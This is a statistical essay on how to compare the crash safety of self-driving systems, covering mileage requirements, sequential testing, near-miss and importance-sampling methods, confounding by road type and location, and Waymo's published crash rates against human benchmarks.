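The best-known mileage figures concern deaths and come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show that they were no worse. If their death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing the improvement with 80% power would take 11 billion miles. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

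Fleets have since grown much larger. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) put Waymo's driverless total at 271 million miles, and *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reported that Waymo was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. The table shows how long various comparisons would take at that pace.

| What the miles have to show | Miles needed | Time at 50 million miles a quarter |
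|---|---|---|
| A system with 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles beats human drivers at 4.06 | 3 million | Under a week |
| One system has 25% fewer reportable crashes than another at 1.28 per million | 170 million each | 10 months |
| One system has 25% fewer injury crashes than another at Waymo's 0.71 per million | 310 million each | 19 months |
| One system has 25% fewer serious-injury crashes than another at Waymo's 0.02 per million | Over 10 billion each | Over 50 years |
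| A system causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, given no deaths in the test | 275 million | 16 months |
| A system causes 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers | 11 billion | Over 55 years |

The 2016 conclusion no longer holds for ordinary crashes and injuries, because a large fleet now drives enough miles to measure their rates within months. It still holds for deaths. Waymo's total is close to the 275-million-mile target, but that target assumes no deaths and a single, unchanging system.

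*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that mileages of this kind are calculated using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection has little bearing on Kalra and Paddock's figures. They calculated the 275 million miles without the normal distribution, and their 11 billion miles would include about 99 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to work well.

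### Software updates and clusters

All these figures assume that the system stays the same while the miles add up. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) pointed out that this was already untrue of Google's first 1.9 million miles. A company that drives 50 million miles a quarter and replaces its software every quarter collects less than a third of the 170 million miles for any one version. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) list software updates among the reasons the crash rate may not stay constant, though they consider the simple constant-rate model a useful approximation.

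Pooling miles from several software versions is easier to justify for a hand-written planner than for a learned one. The planner's engineers can list which rules they changed and when those rules apply, although rules sometimes interact in unintended ways. Retraining a network can change its decisions in any situation, including those the engineers didn't mean to change.

Bayesian statistics can keep some credit for earlier evidence by starting from a stated degree of confidence instead of from nothing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses this approach to calculate how many more death-free miles a fleet needs after one death interrupts a clean record. As the safety claim gets stricter, the total mileage needed grows without limit, but the extra miles due to the death stay below a ceiling. The weak point is the starting confidence, because Betschinske,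 Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, found no standard method for turning experience with an earlier system into a number. They warn that even a small software change can shift behaviour considerably, and recommend a neutral starting point until such a method exists.

Crashes can also come in clusters. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a new roadworks layout that causes an error in one car may cause the same error in ten on the same day. If crashes always came in pairs, 64 crashes would be only 32 independent events. The interval would widen from 0.99–1.63 to about 0.88–1.81 per million, and the miles needed to tell two systems apart would double. An analyst can check for clusters by counting crashes week by week at steady mileage. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, their variance will be about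 equal to their mean. If the variance is twice the mean, the comparison needs roughly twice the miles.

### Looking at the data more than once

Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending an ordinary test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a company plans to drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death, but one person dies. The company continues to 435 million miles, because a test planned at that length from the start would have allowed one death. A system exactly as deadly as human drivers would have passed the original test 5% of the time. The second chance raises this to 7.6%, and a third, allowing two deaths in 578 million miles, raises it to 9.4%. A company that updates its statistics every quarter and announces a result as soon as it becomes significant inflates its error rate in the same way.

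A sequential test allows for continuous checking. The best-known version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares how well two candidate rates explain the record so far. Call the higher rate λ₀ and the lower, better rate λ₁. After m miles and k crashes, the score is

S = (λ₀ − λ₁) · m − k · ln(λ₀ / λ₁)

Every mile without a crash raises the score S slightly, and every crash lowers it by a fixed amount. The system passes when S reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and fails when S drops to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the accepted chance of passing a system whose true rate is λ₀, and β is the accepted chance of failing one whose true rate is λ₁.

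With λ₀ = 1.28 and λ₁ = 0.96 crashes per million miles, α = 5% and β = 20%, a system with k crashes passes once it has driven 8.7 + 0.90k million miles. It fails if its kth crash comes before 0.90k − 4.9 million miles. For example, a system with ten crashes would pass at 17.7 million miles, but would have failed if the tenth had come before 4.1 million. On average the test takes about 44 million miles when the true rate is 0.96 and 28 million when it is 1.28. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 70 million. To compare two systems, an analyst can apply the same method to the weighted coin tosses, one crash at a time.

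However, a system with no crashes has to drive 8.7 million miles to pass the sequential test, whereas it would need only 2.3 million for the rule of three to exclude the higher rate. The required distance also depends on the choice of λ₁, and grows without limit as the two rates get closer. Betschinske and colleagues add that both rates must be no higher than the acceptable limit, or the test no longer caps the chance of passing an unacceptable system. They found that an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems did not meet this condition.

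### Near-misses

Safer systems have fewer crashes to count, so researchers look for evidence that accumulates faster. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the main ways of reducing test mileage and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads. Each method relies on an assumption to reduce the miles needed, and some of those assumptions are more likely to hold for one kind of planner than for the other.

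Near-misses are the most obvious substitute. An analyst measures how close each encounter came to a crash, for instance by the smallest gap in metres or by time-to-collision, the number of seconds until impact if both parties kept their speed and direction. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, then extends the pattern of near-misses to actual contact. The analyst picks a threshold, such as a time-to-collision of one second, records how far each near-miss fell below it, and fits a curve to those shortfalls:

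crash rate = near-miss rate · (1 + ξs/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here s is the shortfall at which the vehicles touch, σ describes how large the shortfalls typically are, and ξ describes how quickly larger ones become rarer. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−s/σ).

Suppose a system has 1,000 near-misses per million miles, σ is 0.15 seconds, and contact occurs at a shortfall of one second. The estimate is 1.3 crashes per million miles if ξ is zero, 6.0 if ξ is 0.1, and 0.02 if ξ is −0.1. A fleet would need many near-misses to estimate ξ that precisely, and even then the curve might change shape between the closest near-miss and a crash. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues applied the method to recordings of everyday driving and obtained crash estimates consistent with traffic statistics, using far less driving than an ordinary test would need. The accuracy depended heavily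 on their choice of closeness measure.

Simple measures of closeness can be poor predictors of crashes. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and co-authors, 2025) reran short pieces of simulated drives that had ended safely, making small changes to see which pieces now ended in a crash. The study then trained a classifier to predict those crashes from time-to-collision, distance and relative speed. The classifier caught between 64% and 86% of the dangerous encounters in four of five traffic scenarios, but only 31% in the fifth. Most of its alarms were wrong, since at best 41% of the encounters it flagged led to a crash.

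The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near-misses. Using it to compare two planners also means assuming that a near-miss of a given closeness is equally likely to become a crash for both. This second assumption is doubtful when one planner is learned and the other hand-written. A planner with a rule to leave 0.7 metres beside parked vans will record few close passes. A planner that copies human drivers may routinely pass at 0.4 metres without touching anything, so it would look more dangerous even if the two crashed equally often.

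Some crashes have no near-misses before them. Thousands of careful decisions to wait behind a parked van would not show how often a car using Autoware's avoidance module crashes mid-swerve, when the module has no rule for oncoming cars. An engineer who knows of that gap can study it separately. A network may have similar gaps, but nobody can find them by reading its weights, so extrapolating to crash rates is riskier for a learned planner.

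### Making dangerous situations more common

Most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in the simulation and then gives each crash less weight to compensate. If a situation x has probability P(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, the estimate from n runs is

crash probability ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.

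For example, suppose that another car cuts in sharply in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The planner hits such a car 5% of the time and never crashes otherwise, so its true crash probability is 5 per million encounters. Ordinary simulation would take about 5 million encounters to produce 25 crashes. If half of all simulated encounters are sharp cut-ins instead, a thousand runs will contain about 500 of them and 25 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash probability is 25 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 5 per million but takes one five-thousandth as many runs.

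The saving depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. A crash in one of the 500 ordinary encounters would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate about 400-fold. If no such crash happens, the rule of three excludes only crash rates above 3 in 500 for ordinary encounters, or 6,000 per million, which is far above 5 per million. The estimate is therefore trustworthy only if the tester has separate reasons to believe that the planner handles ordinary encounters safely.

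Those grounds are easier to find for a hand-written planner, because an engineer can check what its rules do in routine driving. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* that modern systems, especially end-to-end models, can fail unpredictably in routine driving as well as in rare situations.

Liu and colleagues used importance sampling to test Autoware in a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. At each critical moment, their software picked the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made its dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times more likely. To correct for this, they gave each of these moments a weight and multiplied the weights across the run. From about 3,500 runs, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for an average human driver.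 They gave Autoware the true positions of all other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out perception errors, and they excluded runs in which the car got stuck.

The result depends on the simulated traffic being realistic. Without a self-driving car, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This match is limited evidence of realism, because Liu and colleagues had used the same records to set how often simulated drivers make mistakes. To judge which manoeuvres were dangerous, they used a model of a human driver in place of Autoware. A learned planner with weaknesses that no human has would crash in situations that are safe according to this model. The estimate would still be right on average, but it could take a huge number of runs to converge.

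Autoware also crashed so often, about once every 330 miles, that the test hardly needed importance sampling. Ordinary simulation would have given a usable estimate within tens of thousands of miles. Importance sampling is much more useful for a system that crashes once per million miles, but its assumptions also matter more there.

### Searches that hunt for failures

Other tools look for as many failures as possible without trying to keep the traffic representative. Foresee, built by Naziri and Stocco's team, starts with simulated drives that ended without a crash. It finds the moments when another road user came closest to causing one and cuts a six- or ten-second clip around each. It then either replaces the nearest road user with a similar one, such as a faster car, or gives the original a random steering angle, and reruns the clip. Foresee found 128.70% more failures than the same procedure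 applied to randomly chosen moments.

Dividing the number of failures Foresee finds by miles driven does not give a crash rate. Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario as the share of scenarios that cause a failure, with each scenario weighted by how often it occurs in real operation. Foresee has no such weights, and nobody knows how often a real driver would make the random steering movement that caused a particular crash. Before the search began, the researchers also removed the original routes that led to failures, which were some of the best evidence about the rate. Of the 120 routes, 17 led to failures with a system called InterFuser and 9 with another called TransFuser.

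The number of collisions found for the same driving system also depends on how much effort goes into the search. With ten-second clips, Foresee caused 24 collisions for InterFuser when it used one risky moment per route and 94 when it used up to four. An exhaustive search around every second of the drives caused 233.

Even the ranking of two systems can change with the search method. Foresee found 94 collisions for InterFuser and 28 for TransFuser. A cruder version, which chose moments only by how close another road user came, found 30 for InterFuser and 34 for TransFuser. A fair comparison would need a search that is equally good at finding each system's failures, and there is no way to confirm that without already knowing those failures.

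That assumption is especially doubtful when the planners are of different kinds. InterFuser and TransFuser are end-to-end models, and most of their collisions across four further simulated towns were side-on impacts with other vehicles. The team also ran Foresee on Baidu's modular Apollo system, and 21 of its 30 failures were collisions with objects such as poles and walls. When another vehicle edged into Apollo's lane, the planner swerved sharply, the controller overcorrected, and the car wobbled off the road. A tool that disturbs the nearest vehicle may be better at provoking one of these kinds of failure than the other.

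Searches are still useful for finding faults to fix, but finding more faults does not always improve safety more. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search might find dozens of such faults in a planner, and repairing them all could prevent fewer crashes than repairing one fault that shows up every five years. Ordinary driving is also much more likely to expose the five-year fault.

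## Adjusting for where and when each system drives

A crash rate depends on the roads a fleet used as well as the software it ran. Suppose a learned system and a hand-written one have each driven 100 million miles, the first mostly on freeways and the second mostly in cities. A difference in their crash rates could come from the roads, the software or both, and driving more miles on the same roads would not separate the two effects.

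| Road | Learned system | Hand-written system |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 45 crashes in 90 million miles (0.5 per million) | 4 crashes in 10 million miles (0.4 per million) |
| City | 40 crashes in 10 million miles (4 per million) | 270 crashes in 90 million miles (3 per million) |
| Both | 85 crashes in 100 million miles (0.85 per million) | 274 crashes in 100 million miles (2.74 per million) |

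The hand-written system has the lower crash rate on both kinds of road, but its overall rate is more than three times as high as the learned system's, because 90% of its miles are in the city, where both systems crash far more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The type of road is a confounder because it affects the crash rate and also differs between the fleets. Darkness also makes driving riskier, but it would barely distort the comparison if both fleets drove 30% of their miles at night. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles improves on a raw count, but whether the comparison is valid still depends on geography and operating conditions.

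### Reweighting to a common mix of roads

The simplest remedy is to stratify, which means comparing the systems separately on each kind of road. This requires crash counts and mileage for each kind, and it gives several results instead of one. To get a single figure, an analyst can standardize by averaging each system's crash rates across the kinds of road, using the same mix of roads for both systems.

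standardized rate = Σ wₛ · cₛ / mₛ

Here cₛ and mₛ are the system's crashes and miles on road type s, and wₛ is that road type's share of the common mix. The shares add up to 1. If the common mix is half freeway and half city, the learned system's rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.25 crashes per million miles, and the hand-written system's is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.7. The hand-written system's rate is now 24% lower.

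The hand-written system's overall rate would be lower with any mix, because its rate is lower on both types of road. If each system were better on one type, the result would depend on the mix. Suppose the learned system's freeway rate were 0.3 instead of 0.5. The hand-written system would still have the lower overall rate with a half-and-half mix, but the learned system would have the lower rate with any mix that was more than 91% freeway. An analyst should therefore choose the mix before seeing the results and base it on the decision being made. For a city considering a permit, the mix could match the city's own roads.

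Reweighting also widens the margin of error, because it gives more weight to road types where a system has driven little. The variance of a standardized rate is the sum of wₛ² · cₛ / mₛ² over the road types, where wₛ is the weight of a road type, cₛ is the number of crashes on it, and mₛ is the miles driven on it. The learned system's rate of 2.25 crashes per million miles depends mostly on 40 city crashes, so its 95% range runs from about 1.6 to 2.9. The difference between the two systems is 0.55 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range from −0.13 to 1.23, so the hand-written system's advantage could be due to chance even after 100 million miles each.

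An analyst who assumes that the ratio between the systems' rates is the same on every road can get a slightly better estimate with the Mantel–Haenszel method, which gives the most weight to roads where both systems have plenty of data. With this method, the learned system's estimated rate is 1.32 times the hand-written system's. The range is 0.96 to 1.82, which still narrowly includes 1, or no difference.

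Adjusting for more factors leaves fewer crashes in each combination of conditions. Two road types, day and night, wet and dry, and four cities make 32 combinations, with an average of fewer than three of the learned system's 85 crashes in each. A regression model avoids splitting the data this way by assuming, for example, that darkness raises the crash rate by the same factor on a freeway as in a city. Neither approach corrects for anything the data omit. If "city" means quiet residential streets for one fleet and downtown for the other, comparing the reweighted rates is still unfair.

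Analysts should adjust for conditions that the company or its customers impose on the planner, such as the city, the hour and the destination, but not for the planner's own driving decisions. Suppose one planner avoids left turns across oncoming traffic by driving round the block, and has fewer crashes as a result. Stratifying by type of turn would remove that benefit from the comparison. Adjusting for speed or following distance would likewise remove the effects of the planner's decisions.

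### Human benchmarks weighted by location

Most published adjustments compare a fleet with human drivers, whose crash rates also vary from street to street. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how often people would crash if they drove in the same parts of a city as Waymo's cars. They divided three counties into map squares averaging 1.27 square kilometres. For each square, they divided the human crashes in 2022 police records by the miles of human traffic. They then averaged these rates, weighting each square by Waymo's mileage in it:

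benchmark = Σ mₛ(Waymo) · [cₛ(human) / mₛ(human)] / Σ mₛ(Waymo)

The benchmark uses the standardization formula again, with the fleet's own driving as the common mix. Suppose people have 3 crashes per million miles in a suburban square and 9 in a downtown one, and drive half their miles in each. Their overall rate is 6. For a fleet that drives 80% of its miles in the downtown square and 20% in the suburban one, the benchmark is 7.8.

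Weighted by 21.9 million Waymo miles, the human rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco rose 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. It rose 14% in the county that contains Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles County. The higher human rate makes a fleet look better, so one with 2 crashes per million miles would be 75% below the San Francisco rate instead of 66%. All five researchers worked for Waymo, so it matters that others can check the calculation. Waymo now uses the method on its safety data page, where anyone can download the crashes and miles for each square.

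Each kind of crash needs its own adjustment. In Los Angeles, the adjustment raised the benchmark for all injury crashes by 34% but left the benchmark for serious-injury crashes almost unchanged.

The adjustment also changes as a fleet expands. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset district, where people crash less than in the rest of the city, so the adjustment lowered the benchmark at first. It began to raise the benchmark once the service spread to the busier northeast. Anyone comparing an old software version with a new one in San Francisco would also need to adjust for location, because the newer version drove on harder streets.

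Time of day matters less, at least in San Francisco, the only place where Chen and colleagues could test it. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human traffic in 2016. Adjusting for the hour alone raised the benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and by 16% for crashes in which an airbag deployed. The researchers could not adjust for place and time together because the mileage data for individual roads are annual averages. Multiplying the two corrections might count some of the same risk twice, since late-night driving may be concentrated in the busiest districts.

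The method requires accurate crash locations, as well as traffic counts and fleet mileage for each square. It does not correct for weather, season, day of the week or differences between streets within a square. Chen and colleagues expect large squares to obscure real differences and pull the result towards the unadjusted rate. The benchmarks on Waymo's page exclude freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, has since extended them to freeways in several urban areas.

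Human ride-hail drivers might be a more natural benchmark because they carry the same kind of passenger at the same hours, but their mileage and crashes are seldom public. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, examined one such benchmark for San Francisco, which put the human rate at one crash per 15,414 miles. They found it unclear how the benchmark's creators had decided which crashes fell inside the area, and objected that the creators had applied a higher rate to the whole city than the one they themselves trusted most.

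### Why a ratio to human drivers does not rank two systems

If two companies drive in different cities, an analyst can divide each company's crash rate by the crash rate of human drivers in the same city. This helps because heavy traffic and awkward junctions make driving harder for both people and software. If these conditions raised the human and software crash rates by the same factor within each city, the ratio would completely remove the effect of location.

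Waymo's injury crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmarks differ far more, at 6.71 and 2.49, so Waymo's rate is about 0.10 times the human rate in San Francisco and 0.35 times in Los Angeles. If those ratios came from two companies, the one in Los Angeles would look three and a half times worse, mostly because of the difference in human benchmarks. Drunk driving, speeding and people's willingness to report a crash can all vary between cities, and they affect the human benchmark much more than a self-driving car's crash rate.

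Dividing by a human rate can bring back Simpson's paradox. In the opening example, suppose that people have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 in the city. The learned system's rate is then 0.5 times the human rate on freeways and 1.0 times in the city, while the hand-written system's is 0.4 and 0.75 times. People would have 1.3 crashes per million miles on the learned system's mix of roads and 3.7 on the hand-written system's mix. The overall ratios are 0.85 / 1.3 = 0.65 for the learned system and 2.74 / 3.7 = 0.74 for the hand-written one, so the hand-written system again looks worse overall despite being better on both kinds of road. The ranking also depends on how well people drive, because if they had 6 crashes per million miles in the city instead of 4, the ratios would be 0.57 and 0.50, and the hand-written system would correctly rank as better.

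Each ratio compares a fleet with human drivers on that fleet's own roads. Ranking two fleets requires adjusting both to the same mix of places, which requires mileage by place from each. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues agree in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that two automated fleets need to be matched by place and time before they are compared. As of December 2025, they knew of no company except Waymo that had released its mileage by map square, so outsiders could not make this comparison even for two fleets on the same streets.

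### Matching crashes one by one

Another approach is to match each crash with similar ones. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 automated-car crashes in California with five crashes of ordinary cars. The matched crashes happened on the same type of road, at the same place or a similar one within five miles. They also controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. They then used conditional logistic regression, which compares each crash only with its own five matches, so anything all six share cancels out.

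They found that the odds of a crash having happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated cars as for ordinary ones (95% range 2.55 to 10.79). The same ratio was 1.99 for crashes during a turn, 0.34 for crashes in the rain, and 0.17 for broadside collisions.

Like Jang's crash types, these figures describe only the mix of crashes, because every car in the study had crashed and the matching uses no mileage. Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret them as chances of having a crash, and conclude that automated cars crash more often than people at dawn and dusk, which their design can't show. Suppose that, over the same driving, people have 100 crashes, 5 at dusk, and automated cars have 20, 4 at dusk. The odds ratio is (4/16) / (5/95), or 4.75, although the automated cars crashed less often at dusk.

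There are also reasons to doubt the 5.25 itself. The researchers had already matched crashes on time of day, which should leave little difference in daylight between a crash and its matches. In their unmatched data, which include level 2 cars, dawn and dusk account for a smaller share of automated cars' crashes (3.5%) than of ordinary cars' (4.9%), the opposite of what the 5.25 suggests. A person was also sometimes driving the "automated" car. This was true in 72% of the rear-end crashes in which a car built for level 4 hit an ordinary one, and the researchers don't mention removing such cases when they describe the matching.

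A matched study could compare crash rates by using moments of ordinary driving as controls. For each crash, a researcher would draw several random moments from both fleets' driving logs, in the same map square and hour as the crash. If the learned system supplied half of those moments but two-thirds of the crashes, its crash rate would be twice the other system's. This method would adjust for place and time better than the broad categories used in standardization, but it needs detailed logs from both companies and has to discard crashes in places where only one fleet drives.

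### Testing a study with the RAVE checklist

Readers can check a published study for these problems with the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, which is meant partly to help them judge the quality of studies (IIHS, *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research*, 2024). *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen recommendations that came from a two-day meeting of researchers from universities, insurers and industry. Waymo and Cruise staff were among its co-authors, as were Teoh and Kidd, who later led the IIHS study of Waymo's crashes.

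The table applies seven of the recommendations to the matched study. Abdel-Aty and Ding published the study before the checklist came out, so they could not have followed it.

| RAVE recommendation | Abdel-Aty and Ding |
|---|---|
| 1. Make crashes and exposure compatible | No. They match crashes by place and time but have no miles for either side |
| 5. Quantify uncertainty | Yes. Every odds ratio has a 95% range |
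| 6. Cite all data sources | Yes, and the crash data are public |
| 8. Describe the deployment | Partly. They treat different companies' cars as one group |
| 10. Document limitations | Partly. They acknowledge the imbalance in exposure but still draw conclusions about risk |
| 13. Match the conclusions to the design | No. They present shares of crashes as chances of crashing |
| 15. Present incidents per unit of exposure | No. They report odds ratios among crashes |

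A study that doesn't follow the checklist's first recommendation cannot show which system crashes more, however well it follows the rest.

That recommendation also covers units, where mistakes are common. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo's page, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right kind of benchmark. Using 1.9 instead would make the fleet's crash rate look about 1.7 times as high relative to human drivers.

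The second recommendation is for researchers who can't remove a bias to test how much it matters, or to err towards understating the automated system's safety. Erring that way makes sense in a comparison with human drivers. It is harder to apply when one automated system has a learned planner and the other a hand-written one, because understating the safety of either would favour the other. The analyst has to run the comparison with the bias assumed to favour each system in turn, and report whether their safety ranking changes.

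### Miles that only one system drives

All of these methods need both systems to have driven in the same conditions. If the learned system has driven only on freeways and the hand-written one only in cities, each has zero miles on one kind of road, and the standardization formula would divide by zero. A regression model would still produce an answer by assuming, for instance, that city driving raises every system's crash rate by the same factor, but the analyst could not use the data to test that assumption. Even with billions of miles, two such records cannot show which system is safer. If the systems share some roads, the analyst can compare them there and limit the conclusion to those roads.

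The problem is harder to spot when a system refuses difficult miles or hands them to a human driver. Suppose two systems are equally safe, with 1 crash per million miles on ordinary roads and 20 per million in roadworks. System A drives 99 million ordinary miles and 1 million miles of roadworks, and has 119 crashes, or 1.19 per million. System B covers the same routes but hands over to a human driver before the roadworks. It has 99 crashes in 99 million miles, or 1.00 per million, and looks 16% safer. If the data label miles only as "freeway" or "city", reweighting cannot reveal that the two systems drove different kinds of miles.

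Level 2 and level 3 features are designed to hand control back to the driver like this. A crash two minutes into the roadworks would fall outside the federal 30-second window and count as human driving. Driverless fleets can also avoid difficult miles. Chen and colleagues note that Waymo's cars don't operate in heavy fog, rain or blowing sand beyond certain limits, although such weather is rare where they drive. The benchmark can't be corrected for this because there are no data on how many miles people drive in severe weather.

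A fairer test would give both systems the same list of trips. The analyst would count every crash between start and finish, whoever was driving at the time, and report separately how many trips and miles each system refused. System B's record would then include any crashes in the roadworks. The result would describe the system together with its human driver, which is what other road users encounter.

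### Carrying a record to a new city

A company that enters a new city has no record there, so an insurer or regulator has to rely on its record elsewhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) adapts an insurance method to this problem. It uses 648 Waymo crashes from the federal reports between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million driverless miles in four cities. It includes minor crashes regardless of fault, so its crash rates are several times higher than those for police-reportable crashes. They are also about ten times the rate of liability claims, the rate an insurer would need to set a price.

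The method, known as Bühlmann–Straub credibility, blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all the cities:

estimate = Z · (city's own rate) + (1 − Z) · (average rate)

Z = m / (m + K)

Here m is the number of miles driven in the city, and K is the ratio of the random variation within cities to the real differences between them. If cities differ little, K is large and most of the weight goes to the average, which is 5.59 crashes per million miles.

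| City | Own rate per million miles | Weight on own rate (Z) | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The four-city average therefore gets between 54% and 88% of the weight, even where Waymo has driven tens of millions of miles. These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. In a new city Z is zero, so the estimate is just the four-city average. Local experience would get less than 2% of the weight after the first million local miles, and half after about 56 million.

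The differences between the cities may be smaller than they look. Jang had no mileage by city for those months, so the paper divides the total according to each city's share of all Waymo's miles up to December 2025, which gives Phoenix 40% and Austin 6%. But judging by the later totals on Waymo's page, Phoenix accounted for only about 26% of the four cities' new miles in the first half of 2026, and Austin for 11%. If those shares had applied throughout, the rate would be about 4.5 in Phoenix and 5.7 in Austin, instead of 2.90 and 10.15. If the real differences between cities were smaller, the method would give even more weight to the average.

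The basic formula predicts the same rate for Boston as for Denver, so Jang also built a model that draws more on data from similar cities. It divides seven cities into 5,239 small hexagons and describes each by features including its roads, junctions, population and land use. A neural network learns to place hexagons with similar human crash rates close together. The model then converts the distances between cities' average positions into similarity scores. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco and Denver scores 0.76 with Austin.

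For a new deployment, the model forecasts 0.68 crashes per million miles in Miami, 1.18 in Boston and 0.98 in Denver. The 95% ranges are wide, from 0.05 to 11.3 in Miami and from 0.14 to 8.3 in Boston. The central forecasts are implausibly low, since the lowest rate in any of the four existing cities is 2.90. This is probably because the paper's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version behind about 99% of the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by about six. Including it would give roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver, all within the range of the existing cities. As published, the forecasts could mislead a regulator. For example, the paper treats three crashes in the first million miles as a bad start, though that would be better than Waymo's average.

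Jang tested the approach by hiding each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Assuming one rate for every city scored −133, where higher is better. Letting rates differ by city scored −28, and adding the learned similarities scored −30. Much of the improvement over a single rate probably comes from wider forecasts, which allow for Phoenix's low count. That count would be almost impossible if every city had the same rate. The similarity scores brought no visible benefit, and the ranking of the models that let cities differ changed between runs.

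Four cities are too few to show whether similarity helps. In Jang's simulations, a study needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over a simpler measure of similarity. The simulations assumed that crash rates follow the learned similarities, so twelve may be too few. Waymo already reports crashes from more than twelve cities, but a test would also need reliable mileage data for each of them.

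The similarity scores are also based on human crashes, and Jang acknowledges that they may miss risks specific to automated cars, such as unusual roadworks or emergency vehicles. Two cities could be equally dangerous for human drivers while only one has a tram layout that is new to the planner. Engineers could check a hand-written planner's rules for trams, but they would have to test a learned planner on similar layouts or drive it in that city under supervision.

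## What the road records of Waymo, Tesla and others can show

Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't settle whether learned or hand-written planners are safer. Waymo's planner is partly learned, and Tesla has driven too few driverless miles for a close comparison. People still often argue that rules are safer because Waymo uses them and has a better record than Tesla, which drives with a neural network. Waymo does have strong evidence that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

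### What each company's planner is made of

Tesla sells a level 2 feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and runs its robotaxis on a modified version of it. In early 2024, with version 12, Tesla replaced the hand-written code that FSD used on city streets with an end-to-end model. The robotaxi service began in June 2025, so its whole record comes from a learned planner.

Waymo's system is harder to classify as learned or hand-written. Bansal and colleagues were training a learned planner there in 2018, but a research paper doesn't show what software the company's cars were running at the time. In late 2025 Waymo described a large learned model that generates the car's path and a separate layer that checks it, which makes the system a hybrid. Waymo's crash totals cover several years of software, so they don't show how safe any one design is.

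Motional was replacing its rule-based planner in February 2025, when Hu described the new one as a first step towards a fully end-to-end system. Zoox and the now-closed Cruise add little to a comparison of planners because their driverless records are far shorter than Waymo's.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Its benchmark is the human crash rate in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most.

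| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The serious-injury rate is based on only three crashes, the same number that Waymo's figures implied 100 million miles earlier. The upper end of the exact 95% range is about 0.03 per million miles, still less than a sixth of the human rate. The count could rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

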